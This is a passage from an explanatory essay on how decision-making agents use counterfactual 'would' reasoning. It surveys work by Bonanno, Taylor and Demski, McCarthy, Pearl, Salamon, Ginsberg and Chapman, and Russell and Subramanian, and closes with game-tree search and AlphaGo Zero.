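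One of Bonanno's reviewers objected that nobody understands "if" in this artificial way. Bonanno replies that it doesn't matter how Bob understands his own sentences, because the claim is that a theorist can model Bob's deliberation with elementary logic. Lewis-style counterfactuals, by contrast, require a ranking of worlds by their similarity to each world. Doing without that ranking makes the model simpler, but it still needs information about causes. Bonanno provides this information through a function that gives one outcome for each combination of plumbing and tap, and this function fills in the last column of the table.

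### Whose conditional?

A card game, which Bonanno adapts from DeRose and Allan Gibbard, shows that an ordinary conditional can be true and still be bad advice. Pete and Gus each draw a card from a deck numbered 1 to 3. Pete can quit and keep the $1,000 he has already won, or he can play. If he plays, he doubles his money with the higher card and loses everything with the lower one. An observer, Zack, is certain that Pete won't play if Pete knows his card is lower.

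Suppose Zack finds out that Pete has secretly seen Gus's card. Zack can now be confident that if Pete plays, Pete will win, because Zack expects him to play only with a winning card. But if Pete is holding the 1, he would be a fool to act on Zack's conditional. Pete is considering both options, and he believes "if I play, I will lose".

Bonanno's assumption handles this case because it requires Pete to include a world in which he plays his losing card. The case still favours counterfactuals to some extent, because "If Pete played, he would lose" is correct whether Pete or a well-informed observer says it. Ordinary conditionals are a safe guide only when the person forming them doesn't rely on a forecast of the choice.

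### Choosing as finding out

*Decisions are not about changing the world*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, goes further and treats a decision as a discovery about the world rather than a change to it. On this view, a person who decides is like a passenger who watches the landscape go by, updates a map of it, and feels as if she were driving. When Bob decides to turn on the left tap, he discovers that he lives in a world where he turns it on.

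The recommended method is to list the possible worlds with their payoffs and probabilities. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is perfect, the list has only two worlds. In one you take one box and get $1,000,000, and in the other you take both and get $1,000. The list also has two worlds for two people who are certain to reason identically in a prisoner's dilemma. Either both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, or both defect and get $1,000 each. For Bob, the list gives the same answer as before.

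One reader objected that real cars have steering wheels, which drivers use to steer. The reply was that physics contains no "top-down causation", and that things look less like agents the more we know about them. This misses the objection, because a steering wheel works entirely by ordinary physics, yet the car would go somewhere else without it. Comparing an agent to a passenger, or to a child playing a video game on autoplay, wrongly suggests that its choosing has no effect. Bob turns on the left tap because he ranked the worlds by how warm he would be in them.

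Listing worlds is harder when a choice is correlated with something it does not cause. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and often causes a fatal cancer. The cancer affects 99 per cent of people with the lesion and 1 per cent of people without it. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. The post concludes that an agent who smokes has the higher expected payoff. Whether this is right depends on how we assign probabilities to the worlds. Suppose that half of all people smoke, and that 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers have the lesion.

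| How likely is the lesion? | Value of smoking | Value of not smoking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% if she smokes, 10% if she doesn't | $109,000 | $892,000 |
| 50% either way | $501,000 | $500,000 |

If deciding is just learning which world one is in, the first row seems right, because learning that she smokes is evidence that she has the lesion. But the post's conclusion needs something close to the second row, which holds the lesion fixed while the choice varies. The first row corresponds to EDT and the second to CDT, so choosing between them is the old dispute about what to hold fixed, now stated in terms of probabilities. A causal graph is one way to justify using the second row, though the post dismisses such graphs as a distraction here.

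### Eggs and old ladies

Shaffer (2008) thinks that a planner has to know about causes, and that counterfactuals express this knowledge. *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals* starts from an example by the statistician Leonard Savage. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be bad. He can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage made a table of the outcomes of each act for a good egg and for a bad one, and he identified each act with its row.

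Shaffer objects that a cook who doesn't know any causal laws cannot fill in the table. Logic alone doesn't rule out that cracking the sixth egg would turn the others into gold or make them fly away. To decide rationally, the cook needs a probability for each statement of the form "if I were to do this and the egg were bad, that would result". Shaffer calls these statements "deliberative counterfactuals".

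But Shaffer also argues that nobody knows a coherent way to assign probabilities to conditionals. The natural proposal is that the probability of "if A, then X" equals the probability of X given A. David Lewis proved that, except in trivial cases, no proposition has a probability equal to that conditional probability for every set of beliefs a reasoner might hold. Shaffer finds serious faults in the alternatives too, and concludes that neither EDT nor CDT is an adequate model of planning.

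The point about causal knowledge is convincing, but it doesn't show that the knowledge must be counterfactual in form. A cook who believes "if I break a bad egg into the bowl, I will ruin the other five" knows enough to choose well. Bonanno's function from circumstances and actions to outcomes contains the same kind of knowledge. A defender of ordinary conditionals can also use Lewis's result, since an agent that works directly with the probability of X given A doesn't need a proposition whose probability matches it.

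Alan Hájek (2024) argues in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that consequentialism, the moral theory that the right action is the one with the best consequences, needs counterfactuals to judge actions. Suppose you could help an old lady across the street or go to the pub, and you help her. Your trip to the pub never happened, so it has no consequences. Only the action you took has any, so it is trivially both the best and the worst. To be useful, the theory has to compare what you did with what would have followed if you had gone to the pub.

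Hájek doubts that there are facts about what would have happened if you had acted differently, even under determinism. "If you had gone to the pub" does not specify whether you would have walked in 17 or 18 milliseconds after a given second. Tiny differences like this can affect which children people later conceive, and so whether the distant future contains more saints or more tyrants. Hájek concludes that there is no truth about whether helping an old lady was better overall than going to the pub. The possible remedies he considers include using probabilities and counting only short-term consequences, in no great detail.

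These difficulties affect judging an action more than choosing one. Bob doesn't need to know which water molecule will land on him first to choose a tap. Before he touches either tap, neither option is counterfactual yet, so he can compare what he expects from each. To say afterwards that he chose the wrong tap, he has to talk about what would have happened if he had chosen the other one.

### Taylor's two alternatives

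Jessica Taylor, a researcher on the foundations of artificial agents, wanted to do without logical counterfactuals. She imagines a robot that learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and gets X. The robot still wants to say it could have taken Y, but then A would have had to return Y, which is mathematically impossible.

Taylor describes one way out, counterfactual nonrealism, which denies that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before acting, the robot is uncertain what it will do. It can work out which results follow from "I take X" and from "I take Y", and take the action with the best guaranteed result. Once it has had longer to think and knows that it took X, every conditional that begins "if I took Y" is trivially true. Taylor saw two drawbacks. Agents that know different amounts will disagree about whether a choice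 was good, with no neutral way to settle the disagreement. And an agent that becomes sure of its action too early can be misled by spurious counterfactuals.

Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, replied that material conditionals are a poor way to develop this idea, partly because they lead an agent to refuse to cross the troll bridge. He would use conditional probabilities, and treat them as basic instead of calculating them by division. An agent could then have a sensible probability for "I get $10, given that I take the $10" even if it was certain not to take it. He claimed, without giving a proof there, that such an agent could handle both the troll bridge and the five-and-ten problem. Taylor agreed that the bridge is a problem for nonrealists who use the chicken rule, and thought they probably have to use it.

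By then she preferred another view, on which an agent's source code depends on its policy. If the robot had taken Y, it would have been running a different program, B, and would have seen B when it looked at its code. This supposition is coherent because it doesn't require A to return an output that A doesn't return. It also avoids the problem of spurious proofs, since a proof that A outputs X implies nothing absurd about a robot that takes Y and so isn't running A.

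Demski doubted that this solved much, and asked what the programmers would have done if the code had been different. Taylor answered that they would have written B, so something earlier would have been different too. Traced back far enough, the differences would start with other initial conditions, laws or random events. This is close to Dorr's way of supposing a different past, and Demski argued that it could badly mislead the agent.

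Suppose an agent has faced the five-and-ten problem many times, and going left has always paid 10. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a universe that produced an agent that goes right despite this experience. That universe may be very different from ours. For example, five-and-ten problems might be rare there, and going right might usually pay 100. The agent would then go right expecting 100 and get 5.

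Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals have a worse form of the same difficulty. If an agent that seems to maximize some quantity takes the inferior option, then either that option really maximizes the quantity, the agent is maximizing something else, or it isn't a maximizer at all. Logical counterfactuals require the first explanation, which she considers the strangest. Demski found her approach more plausible after this, but still expected it to fail. He suggested that if a tenth of the universes with odd agents were very rich, the agent might continue to go right about one time in ten in order to resemble the agents in the rich universes.

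Taylor compared this to the smoking lesion problem and expected her theory to have a lot in common with EDT. She did not claim to have worked it out, but she argued that a theory of policy-dependent code is only unfinished, while logical incoherence is a permanent obstacle to any theory of logical counterfactuals. That is a fair reason to pursue the idea, but Demski's example shows that an agent can still choose terribly when it reasons from a coherent supposition.

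### Learning from what did not happen

Bob is now standing under cold water, and he knows that he turned on the left tap. "If I turned on the right tap, I got hot water" and "if I turned on the right tap, I got champagne" are now both trivially true, because he didn't turn on the right tap. He can't use either to decide what to do tomorrow, but he can use the counterfactual "if I had turned on the right tap, I would have got hot water".

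John McCarthy made this distinction in a draft called *The AI uses of counterfactuals* (1985). A planner can replace "if I had some oars, I could cross the river" with "if I get some oars, I will be able to cross the river", and he thought straightforward planning loses nothing by the change. But he thought counterfactuals help people learn more from an experience. For example, a driver who has just beaten a train to a level crossing can learn from the fact that she would have died if there had been another train on the other track.

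He later developed the idea with Tom Costello in *Useful Counterfactuals* (Costello and McCarthy 1999), where they argue that counterfactuals let a reasoner learn from experiences it did not quite have. In one of their examples, a driver overtakes near the top of a hill and nothing happens, but if another car had come over the hill at that moment, there would have been a head-on collision. A driver who believes this will overtake more cautiously. Suppose a car comes over the hill on one in 200 such occasions. A driver would then have a 61 per cent chance of overtaking there 100 times without a crash, and one who learned only from actual results might conclude that it was safe.

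On their account, the truth of such a sentence depends on an approximate theory, which covers one part of the world and leaves out the rest. McCarthy's draft *Counterfactuals and Approximate Theories* (1986) illustrates this with two ski instructors who watch a beginner fall. One says the beginner would have stayed up if he had bent his knees. The other says he needed to put his weight on his downhill ski. They watch a videotape, and the first agrees that the second was right.

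The tape shows only the fall, so the instructors can use it to settle their argument only because they share a theory of skiing. The theory treats the skier as a set of jointed masses and gives the result of moving the joints in various ways on various slopes. It does not predict which movements he will make, so the instructors can change one movement and work out what would have happened. Costello and McCarthy call the simplest case a cartesian counterfactual, because it works like changing one coordinate of a point. The point (1, 2, 3) is √14, or about 3.7, from the origin. If its first coordinate were 7, the distance would be √62, or about 7.9. The question "If the point were 5 away from (2, 2, 2), how far would it be from the origin?" has no clear answer because it does not specify which coordinates to change, and McCarthy was content to leave such questions unanswered.

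This also helps with the question that opens Salamon's puzzle, which is what the estimates for untaken actions are supposed to be accurate about. McCarthy suggests in his notes *Qualitatively Approximate theories* (1986) that we test an approximate theory as a whole, by its many correspondences with reality, even if we cannot check every sentence separately. Nobody can observe this beginner making that turn with his weight on the other ski, but instructors see thousands of turns, and a theory that got most of them wrong would not last.

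### Pearl's objection

In a published review discussion, Judea Pearl objected that all true counterfactuals are useful, because they carry the same information as scientific laws. For instance, we can use Ohm's law to work out what the voltage across a resistor would have been if the current had been different. He also thought that ordinary "domain knowledge" could serve every purpose on Costello and McCarthy's list, and that depending on an approximate theory is nothing special, since every theory is approximate. He wanted a general procedure for deciding what to change and what to keep, and his own was to change one mechanism and leave the others alone.

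Costello and McCarthy replied that people learn nothing from some counterfactuals, such as "if Caesar had been in charge in Korea, he would have used catapults". They said much the same about Pearl's example of a prisoner who would still have died if one member of a firing squad had not fired. In their view, a useful counterfactual has consequences that are not counterfactual. The sentence about the hill, for example, implies that overtaking there is unsafe. They thought such consequences were the reason people use counterfactuals. They conceded that their theory does not explain where the coordinates or mechanisms come from.

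Pearl seems right about what the learner ends up with. The driver could have reached the same conclusion from two ordinary beliefs, that cars sometimes come over the hill and that an overtaking car will hit them if they do. Bob can also learn without considering what would have happened today. From the cold water he infers that the left tap is connected to the cold pipe and the right tap to the hot one, which gives him a new conditional for tomorrow, "if I turn on the right tap, I will get hot water."

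But Bob needs more than a record of what happened. Pearl gives the example of a theory with a single rule, "if A then B", where A and B are both true. The rule alone doesn't determine whether B would have been false if A had been false. Someone has to extend it to cover what happens without A. Similarly, Bob can't infer anything about the right tap from "if I turn on the left tap, I get cold water". He has to know how both taps depend on the plumbing, and anyone who knows that can also work out what would have come out of the tap Bob didn't turn.

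Experiments on people suggest that imagining alternatives does not replace this knowledge. In *Learning to Plan from Actual and Counterfactual Experiences*, Yang and Gerstenberg (2025) had participants cross grids while trying to avoid hidden quicksand, and asked some to construct alternatives to the paths they had taken. The alternative paths were safer, but these participants did not learn a better model of the grid. We might expect this if people build alternatives from what they already know, though the result could differ in tasks where planning is harder than remembering.

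People seem to select which alternatives to think about. *Good and consequential counterfactual outcomes are prioritized during learning* (Nussenbaum and Daw, 2025) reports a study of 69 people, in which participants gave most weight to alternatives with large outcomes and to those better than the option they had chosen. This is a sensible use of limited time if the goal is to choose better next time.

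### Do these proposals remove "would" calculations?

These accounts reinterpret counterfactual estimates as beliefs about an open future. Bob is still a CSA in Bonanno's version, and one of his two estimates is about a tap he won't touch. The same is true of someone who lists possible worlds, and of Taylor's robot under either of her proposals.

An agent that doesn't know its choice can avoid asking about impossible events, but it still has to decide which worlds to include and how likely each one is. In the smoking lesion problem, this is as hard as interpreting "would". Demski added that even a policy is counterfactual, since it includes what the agent would do if it observed something it never observes. So a nonrealist who evaluates whole policies may already be relying on the counterfactual facts whose existence she denies.

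An agent could avoid "would" calculations altogether by looking up its response in a table, but none of these authors proposes that.

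## When does a designer gain by building an agent that evaluates options?

An agent that looks up its responses in a table makes no "would" calculations, but its designer may have made them when she filled in the table. A designer can therefore evaluate options beforehand or build an agent that evaluates them as situations arise.

In 2009 Salamon outlined an argument about this choice. She planned a series of posts but seems to have published only the first three, so much of the argument exists only as an outline. In it, a designer sends an agent called Joe into the world to earn as much as possible for her.

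### Salamon's design argument

The designer starts with no assumptions about Joe's world, so anything about Joe might affect what she earns, including his weight and the heat from his circuits. Her best option might be a bundle of wires that happens to have good physical effects and is nothing like an agent. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, mention a real device of this kind. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by varying them and keeping the best, to produce an oscillating circuit. The result was a makeshift radio instead of a normal oscillator. It used the tracks on the circuit board to amplify signals from nearby computers. The circuit's success depended on its physical layout and on what else was in the room, so nobody could have explained it from a list of intended inputs and outputs.

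Salamon then adds what she calls the policy-equivalence assumption, which is that only Joe's actions, and the actions he would have taken in response to other inputs, can affect the outcome. The actions he would have taken matter when, for example, a predictor fills a box according to what Joe would do. The fruit agent meets this condition because it gets the same fruit whether it runs seven lines of code or one.

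Under this assumption, the designer can put any calculation inside Joe without penalty, as long as his policy stays the same. She can build in the calculation she would have used to work out what Joe should do, and connect the answer to his motors. This makes Joe a CSA. He gets his counterfactuals from her, because his estimate of what would happen if he followed a policy is the same as her estimate of what would happen if she built an agent that followed it.

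The argument so far shows only that evaluating options does Joe no harm. A designer with unlimited computing power could hard-code the best policy in advance and earn just as much. Salamon concludes that a CSA leaves the designer better off only if computation is limited. In her example, a chess-playing agent can wait for its opponent's move and spend all its effort on the resulting position, whereas a designer who stored the agent's replies in advance would have to prepare for every position that might arise.

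### Evaluating beforehand or on arrival

How much work the designer saves depends on how many situations are possible, how many of them Joe meets, and how often they recur. Suppose Joe has 40 sensors, each either on or off, and any combination can occur. To give Joe a complete table of best actions, the designer would have to evaluate 2⁴⁰ situations, or about 1.1 trillion. If Joe instead works out the best action in each situation as he meets it, and he meets 10,000 different ones, he makes only 10,000 evaluations. At one evaluation per second, Joe would need less than three hours and the designer almost 35,000 years.

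Suppose instead that the same 100 situations recur, 10,000 times in all, and that the designer knows which ones they are. She can evaluate each situation once and store the answers, which takes 100 evaluations, whereas Joe would need 10,000 if he worked out the answer each time.

| | Fill in the table beforehand | Evaluate on every arrival | Evaluate once, then store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 different situations out of 2⁴⁰ | 1.1 trillion | 10,000 | 10,000 |
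| 100 known situations, met 10,000 times | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

The last column describes an agent that evaluates a situation when it first meets it and remembers the answer. It never makes more evaluations than the other two, because the number of different situations it meets cannot exceed either the number that are possible or the number of occasions. It also works if the designer has no idea which 100 situations will recur. The costs are memory, the time needed to look answers up, and the risk that a stored answer will be wrong after the payoffs change. (Animals' habits may involve a similar compromise.)

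Leonard Savage, whose omelette example appeared earlier, treated the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. One of the acts open to his cook is to break the egg into the bowl "and in case of disaster have toast". Savage (1972) associated this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap", and the opposite with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". He thought it ridiculous to demand that anyone settle a policy for their whole life in advance, and that people could not even plan a picnic or play chess that way. In practice, they look before they leap only within a problem small enough to allow it, but he could not give general rules for choosing that problem.

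*Making decisions in large worlds* uses the same proverbs to define two kinds of world. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large world you can't cross some bridges before you come to them. Salamon's argument that CSAs have an advantage applies only to large worlds.

### Can a short set of rules do the same job?

The designer might avoid both the huge table and the evaluations if she could write the policy down more briefly. Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* argues that for most policies she can't. It criticizes Marcel Schoppers's "universal plans", which tell a robot what to do in every situation so that it never has to stop and plan.

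Ginsberg's argument compares the number of plans with the number of circuits that could carry them out. Suppose a robot has n on-off sensors and a devices that it can switch on or off. For each of the 2ⁿ situations, a plan can specify any of the 2ᵃ combinations of devices, so there are (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) plans. A circuit made of g gates with two inputs each can take at most

16ᵍ × (g + n)^(2g + a)

forms, because there are 16 types of gate and each of the 2g + a connections can come from any of the g gates or n sensors. If the number of circuits is to match the number of plans, g must be roughly of the order of 2ⁿ. For 40 sensors and a single yes-or-no action, the formula gives about 15 billion gates. This is smaller than 1.1 trillion but still enormous, and it approximately doubles with each new sensor.

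This is a result about arbitrary plans, and a useful plan is unlikely to be arbitrary. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that similar reasoning would prove vision impossible, since it would take exponential work in the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure, which a designer can exploit. Ginsberg had given the example of stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", for which a universal plan would have to cover more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that solves a more general problem, which is to copy any stack of lettered blocks. It works roughly as follows:

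1. Put a marker on the bottom block of the stack to be copied.
2. Find a spare block with the same letter.
3. Move any blocks on top of it to the table, one at a time.
4. Put the spare block on the new stack.
5. Move the marker up one block. If it is over empty space, stop. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Chapman ran Blockhead with 45 blocks, which allow 45! (about 10⁵⁶) arrangements, and reports that it acts correctly in all of them. Its central circuit has only 152 gates. Blockhead has no world model and never estimates what would happen if it moved a block. It does rely on a separate visual system to find blocks and keep track of the markers, and Chapman simplified that system by giving it direct access to the program's data about the blocks. Even so, the example shows that an agent can handle a vast number of situations without a vast table or "would" calculations. Blockhead doesn't need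 to distinguish between all the things that might be on top of a block in order to dig it out.

Variables that can stand for any object allow a similar saving. According to *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994), a world of N blocks has roughly Nᴺ states, but universal plans for it grow only in proportion to N³. Going from 10 blocks to 20 therefore makes the plan about eight times as large, while the number of states rises from about 10¹⁰ to about 10²⁶.

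The strongest alternative to evaluation is therefore a short set of good rules, so a designer gains most from evaluation when she can't find one. Ginsberg described a case where she seems unlikely to. A robot is trying to put one block on top of another while a baby keeps moving the first block. After a few attempts, a person might carry both blocks together or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best solution might depend on whose baby it is. A designer who had not foreseen the problem would have no reason to write a rule for it, but an agent that could predict the results of unfamiliar actions might still find a solution.

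Ginsberg accepted that designers can plan in advance for likely events, and even for "vaguely likely" ones, but he objected to storing a response to everything. Chapman admitted that his video-game program Pengi was specific to one task, did not improve with practice, and could not handle some kinds of new situation. He regarded these as faults of the program, not of his approach, and thought that some tasks require planning.

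The two sides agreed more than the titles of their papers suggest. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguishes plans that cover every situation from stored plans that mainly preserve the results of earlier planning. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) also describes universal plans as a way to save time by using more storage. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed a design in which one of the stored responses could be "plan", so that the agent looks up what to do in familiar situations and evaluates its options in the rest.

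The later paper *On the Size of Reactive Plans* shows why designers have to compromise. No general method can produce universal plans that are compact, quick to use and complete, unless a widely held conjecture about the difficulty of computation is false. Complete plans are easy to provide if they can be slow or very large, since a slow plan can compute each answer when it is needed, as a CSA does, and a very large one can store every answer.

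### Is an agent only a compressed table?

In the 2009 discussion, Vladimir Nesov doubted that Salamon had drawn a real distinction between CSAs and other designs. He argued that an agent is itself a jumble of wires, a highly compressed equivalent of a lookup table. A good decision theory would then be a general method for designing good jumbles.

This correctly describes behaviour, and under the policy-equivalence assumption only behaviour affects the designer's earnings. But the same description fits Blockhead, which compresses an enormous table without evaluating anything. To distinguish Blockhead from a CSA, we have to check whether the system contains estimates that affect its choice.

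To compress an ordinary file, the designer needs to have the file first, but she can write an evaluating program without knowing what it will do in any particular situation, so nobody ever has to produce the full table. She can also change the program's goals easily. To change the value of the left-hand square in the fruit program from −100 to 50, she edits one number. With a stored table, she would have to find and recalculate every entry that the old value had influenced.

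One commenter on Salamon's outline noted that building agents lets a designer spread the computation of her decisions over time and space. Joe can do the part of the calculation that depends on his surroundings once he is there to observe them.

### The best program for a given machine

A designer also has to consider which programs her machine can run in the time available. Russell and Subramanian base their standard of rationality on this constraint in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They observe that a chess program could be certain to choose the right move eventually but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. In a tournament, it would run out of time and lose.

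Let M be the machine, L the set of programs it can run, and E the set of environments it may face, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the expected payoff from running program l on M in those environments. The bounded-optimal program is

l* = the program l in L with the highest V(l, M, E).

A perfectly rational agent, by contrast, has the best possible mapping from observations to actions, even if no program on M can produce it in time. A bounded-optimal program always exists if the machine can run only finitely many programs. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million programs. At least one of them would have the best expected results in tournament chess.

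The definition doesn't require that program to evaluate options. Russell and Subramanian say that an agent may contain an explicit representation of its payoffs but need not. Their definition also avoids part of Salamon's puzzle because it works in a deterministic environment, where each program produces a single history and the designer compares the histories of different programs.

They illustrate the effect of time limits with three procedures that take 2, 5, and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5, and 0.7, respectively. Quality is the expected reward for acting on a procedure's answer. In the table, the descriptions of the procedures and the two fixed deadlines are additions for illustration. In the last column, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds.

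| Procedure | Deadline at 3 seconds | Deadline at 8 seconds | Random deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a stored rule (2 s) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Look a little way ahead (5 s) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Look far ahead (7 s) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

With a deadline at 3 seconds, a designer should build an agent that uses the stored rule, even though that rule gives the worst answers. With a deadline at 8 seconds, she should build one that looks far ahead. If the deadline is random, looking a little way ahead is better than looking far ahead, because the longer calculation has only a 30 per cent chance of finishing in time. A mail-sorting machine has a similar deadline, because it jams unless it reads each address and sends the letter to a bin before the next letter arrives.

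The mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a rational agent should account for the time and effort of deliberation in each decision. But working out how much to deliberate also takes time, and can be harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian avoid this difficulty by assessing whole programs. A program that uses a crude rule to decide when to stop deliberating may still be the best one for its machine.

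This moves the hard calculation to the designer, who also has limits. The computer scientist Sanmay Das points out that the designer needs to know which problems to expect, and that even then, finding the best program is usually intractable. So in practice she can compare only a few designs, and she needs tests to measure how much a particular program gains from looking ahead.

### When the inner workings matter

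The policy-equivalence assumption fails if the agent's calculations have important effects apart from their influence on its policy. In Salamon's example, the fruit agent stands on a thin ledge of ice, and the heat from running seven lines might melt the ledge while the heat from one line would not. Soares and Fallenstein add that the designer may overlook such effects in her own reasoning. A causal model that represents Joe's action as a single variable leaves out the transistors that produce it, and it is not obvious how she could learn from the model that a certain action would take so much computing that Joe would overheat.

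Calculation time is a less straightforward case. A commenter on Salamon's outline objected that an agent must decide fast enough to act, so its algorithm is at least part of its policy. Russell and Subramanian's definition of behaviour fits this objection because it covers what an agent does at every moment, including doing nothing while it thinks. By their definition, two chess programs behave differently if they choose the same move but one takes a minute longer. Slow thinking then doesn't violate the policy-equivalence assumption, but the designer can no longer add whatever calculation she likes without changing the policy, because a longer calculation delays the action.

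Other people may also be able to read the agent's code. The assumption still holds if they respond only to what the agent would do, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem. It fails for the troll at the bridge, which punishes an agent for crossing for a dumb reason. A more ordinary example is a trader who deals only with agents she can verify to be honest. She might accept a one-line program but reject a long one with the same policy because she couldn't follow it.

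A further problem, which Salamon listed as unsolved, arises if two agents can each respond to the other's whole policy. Suppose Ann has m policies, and Bob can respond to each by cooperating or defecting. A policy for Bob specifies a response to each of Ann's, so he has 2ᵐ policies. If Ann can respond to each of those in the same way, she has 2 to the power of 2ᵐ policies, which is more than m for any finite m. A designer therefore can't describe agents that read each other's policies simply by listing every input and the response to it.

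Salamon also conjectured that CSAs might not be useful after a "singularity", meaning here a transformation of the world by machines far more intelligent than humans. Matter might then be arranged to compute almost as efficiently as physics allows, and the physical side effects of a computation could matter more relative to its output. She gave no estimate of their size. The conjecture also doesn't favour any particular alternative to CSAs, since filling in and storing a trillion-entry table would use matter and energy too. If the physical effects of an agent's inner workings are too large to ignore, the designer has to include them in her comparison, and an agent that evaluates its options could still be the better choice.

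### Which "would"s will a designer build in?

Joe gets his counterfactuals from his designer, so a designer with different ones might build a different Joe. To decide how Joe should interpret "would", she has to rely on her own interpretation, and someone could ask why she should use that one. Salamon acknowledged this regress but called it non-vicious. A regress is vicious if we can't take any step without first completing an endless series of earlier ones, but any actual designer already has some way of making decisions. We can therefore ask what kind of agent a designer who uses decision theory X would build in given circumstances, and Salamon thought we could learn a good deal from the answers.

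Suppose a designer who uses CDT is building Joe to face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor will examine him once he is finished. Her choice of design will cause the forecast, which determines whether the opaque box holds the million. She therefore builds a one-boxer, although she would take both boxes if she faced the problem herself after the forecast.

Joe's rule is to follow the policy his creator would have chosen. Salamon identified this rule with updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent that uses UDT chooses a policy without updating on its observations, then follows that policy. Salamon noted that such an agent would pay $100 in counterfactual mugging. In the usual version of this problem, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks Joe for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives him $10,000, but only if he would have paid after tails.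 Once Joe has seen tails, paying gains him nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 to his designer if the predictor is never wrong, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein show that a designer who uses CDT would not adopt every part of what they call UDT. They consider a CDT agent that can rewrite its own code, and so in effect designs its successor. Someone is about to copy the agent and make the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, the agent's choice of code will affect both copies, so it rewrites itself to cooperate. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it treats the other copy's behaviour as fixed, so it makes no change and defects.

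The time of design therefore matters. An agent that uses CDT at time t would build a successor that always chooses what would have been best given the causal relations at t. This successor does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after t but still does badly in those that began earlier.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the remaining weakness with a blackmailer who has a copy of the agent's original code. He can release a computer virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if studying the code makes him confident that the agent will pay. The agent can rewrite itself after he has obtained the code but before he decides. It would do best to rewrite itself to refuse, because he could work out from the original code that it would do this, and he would then not release the virus.

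An agent that uses CDT does not take the opportunity. Rewriting itself cannot causally affect the old copy of the code, so it regards the blackmailer's prediction as fixed. If he releases the virus, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so it prefers to remain an agent that pays. Depending on how it draws its causal graph, it might spend $49 million to stop someone from turning it into an agent that refuses. Any successor it would choose to build has the same weakness.

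Agents that can redesign themselves therefore don't necessarily end up with good "would"s, because each one judges a proposed change by the "would"s it already has. Salamon's argument can also start from a designer who sees herself as choosing an algorithm's output everywhere the algorithm runs. If her payoff depends only on those outputs, she can again put her own calculation inside the agent without reducing her payoff. That agent would treat the blackmailer's study of its original code as another instance of its own decision and would refuse to pay.

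## Do programs and trained networks do better when they look ahead?

A designer can measure what her agent gains from "would" calculations by running it with and without them. Board games suit this test because their rules fix what each move leads to. Many game programs also have one part that suggests a move from the current position alone and another that looks ahead, and the designer can switch the second part off. Go and chess programs play much better with lookahead on. Some networks look ahead internally, although nobody programmed them to.

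### Searching a game tree

Suppose White can capture a pawn or retreat a knight, and Black has two replies to each move. A pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9.

| White's move | Black's reply | White's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the pawn | Quiet move | +1 |
| Capture the pawn | Take White's queen | −8 |
| Retreat the knight | Quiet move | 0 |
| Retreat the knight | Lose a pawn by mistake | +1 |

A simple game-tree search works like this:

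```
1  for each of White's moves m:
2      for each of Black's replies r:
3          score[r] = White's gain after m and then r
4      estimate[m] = the lowest of these scores
5  play the move with the highest estimate
```

For the capture, line 3 finds +1 and −8, and line 4 stores −8 because the program assumes Black will choose the reply worst for White. For the retreat, line 4 stores 0. Line 5 therefore retreats the knight. A program that looked only one move ahead would compare +1 with 0 and capture the pawn.

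A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead covers about 900 positions and looking six moves ahead about 729 million. Programs must therefore stop early and estimate who is winning. Many of them use Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its effort on promising moves. A neural network gives each move a prior probability P and gives each position a value between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). In the version that Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes, each pass through the tree follows the move with the highest

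Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value found so far after that move, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the number of visits to the position. Suppose the network initially assigns 0.7 to the capture and 0.3 to the retreat. After 100 visits, the search has tried the capture 30 times with an average of −0.3, and the retreat 70 times with an average of 0.1. The capture now scores about 0.04 and the retreat about 0.16, so the next pass explores the retreat even though the network initially favoured the capture.

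Chess makes "would" calculations easy because the rules supply both the options and their immediate consequences. An animal looking for food has no list of legal moves. One participant in the 2009 discussion suggested that its options might include lying low to save energy, switching to smaller prey, or travelling towards the sun. Something has to construct these options from a continuous range of movements, and no rules specify their consequences. Results from board games therefore show how much look-ahead helps an agent that already has good options and a correct model.

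### Switching the search off

The best-known comparison comes from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe training it for about 40 days on games against itself and then entering it in a tournament in two forms. One played the move to which the network gave the highest probability, and the other searched for five seconds before each move. The version without search was rated 3,055 and the version with search 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of winning.

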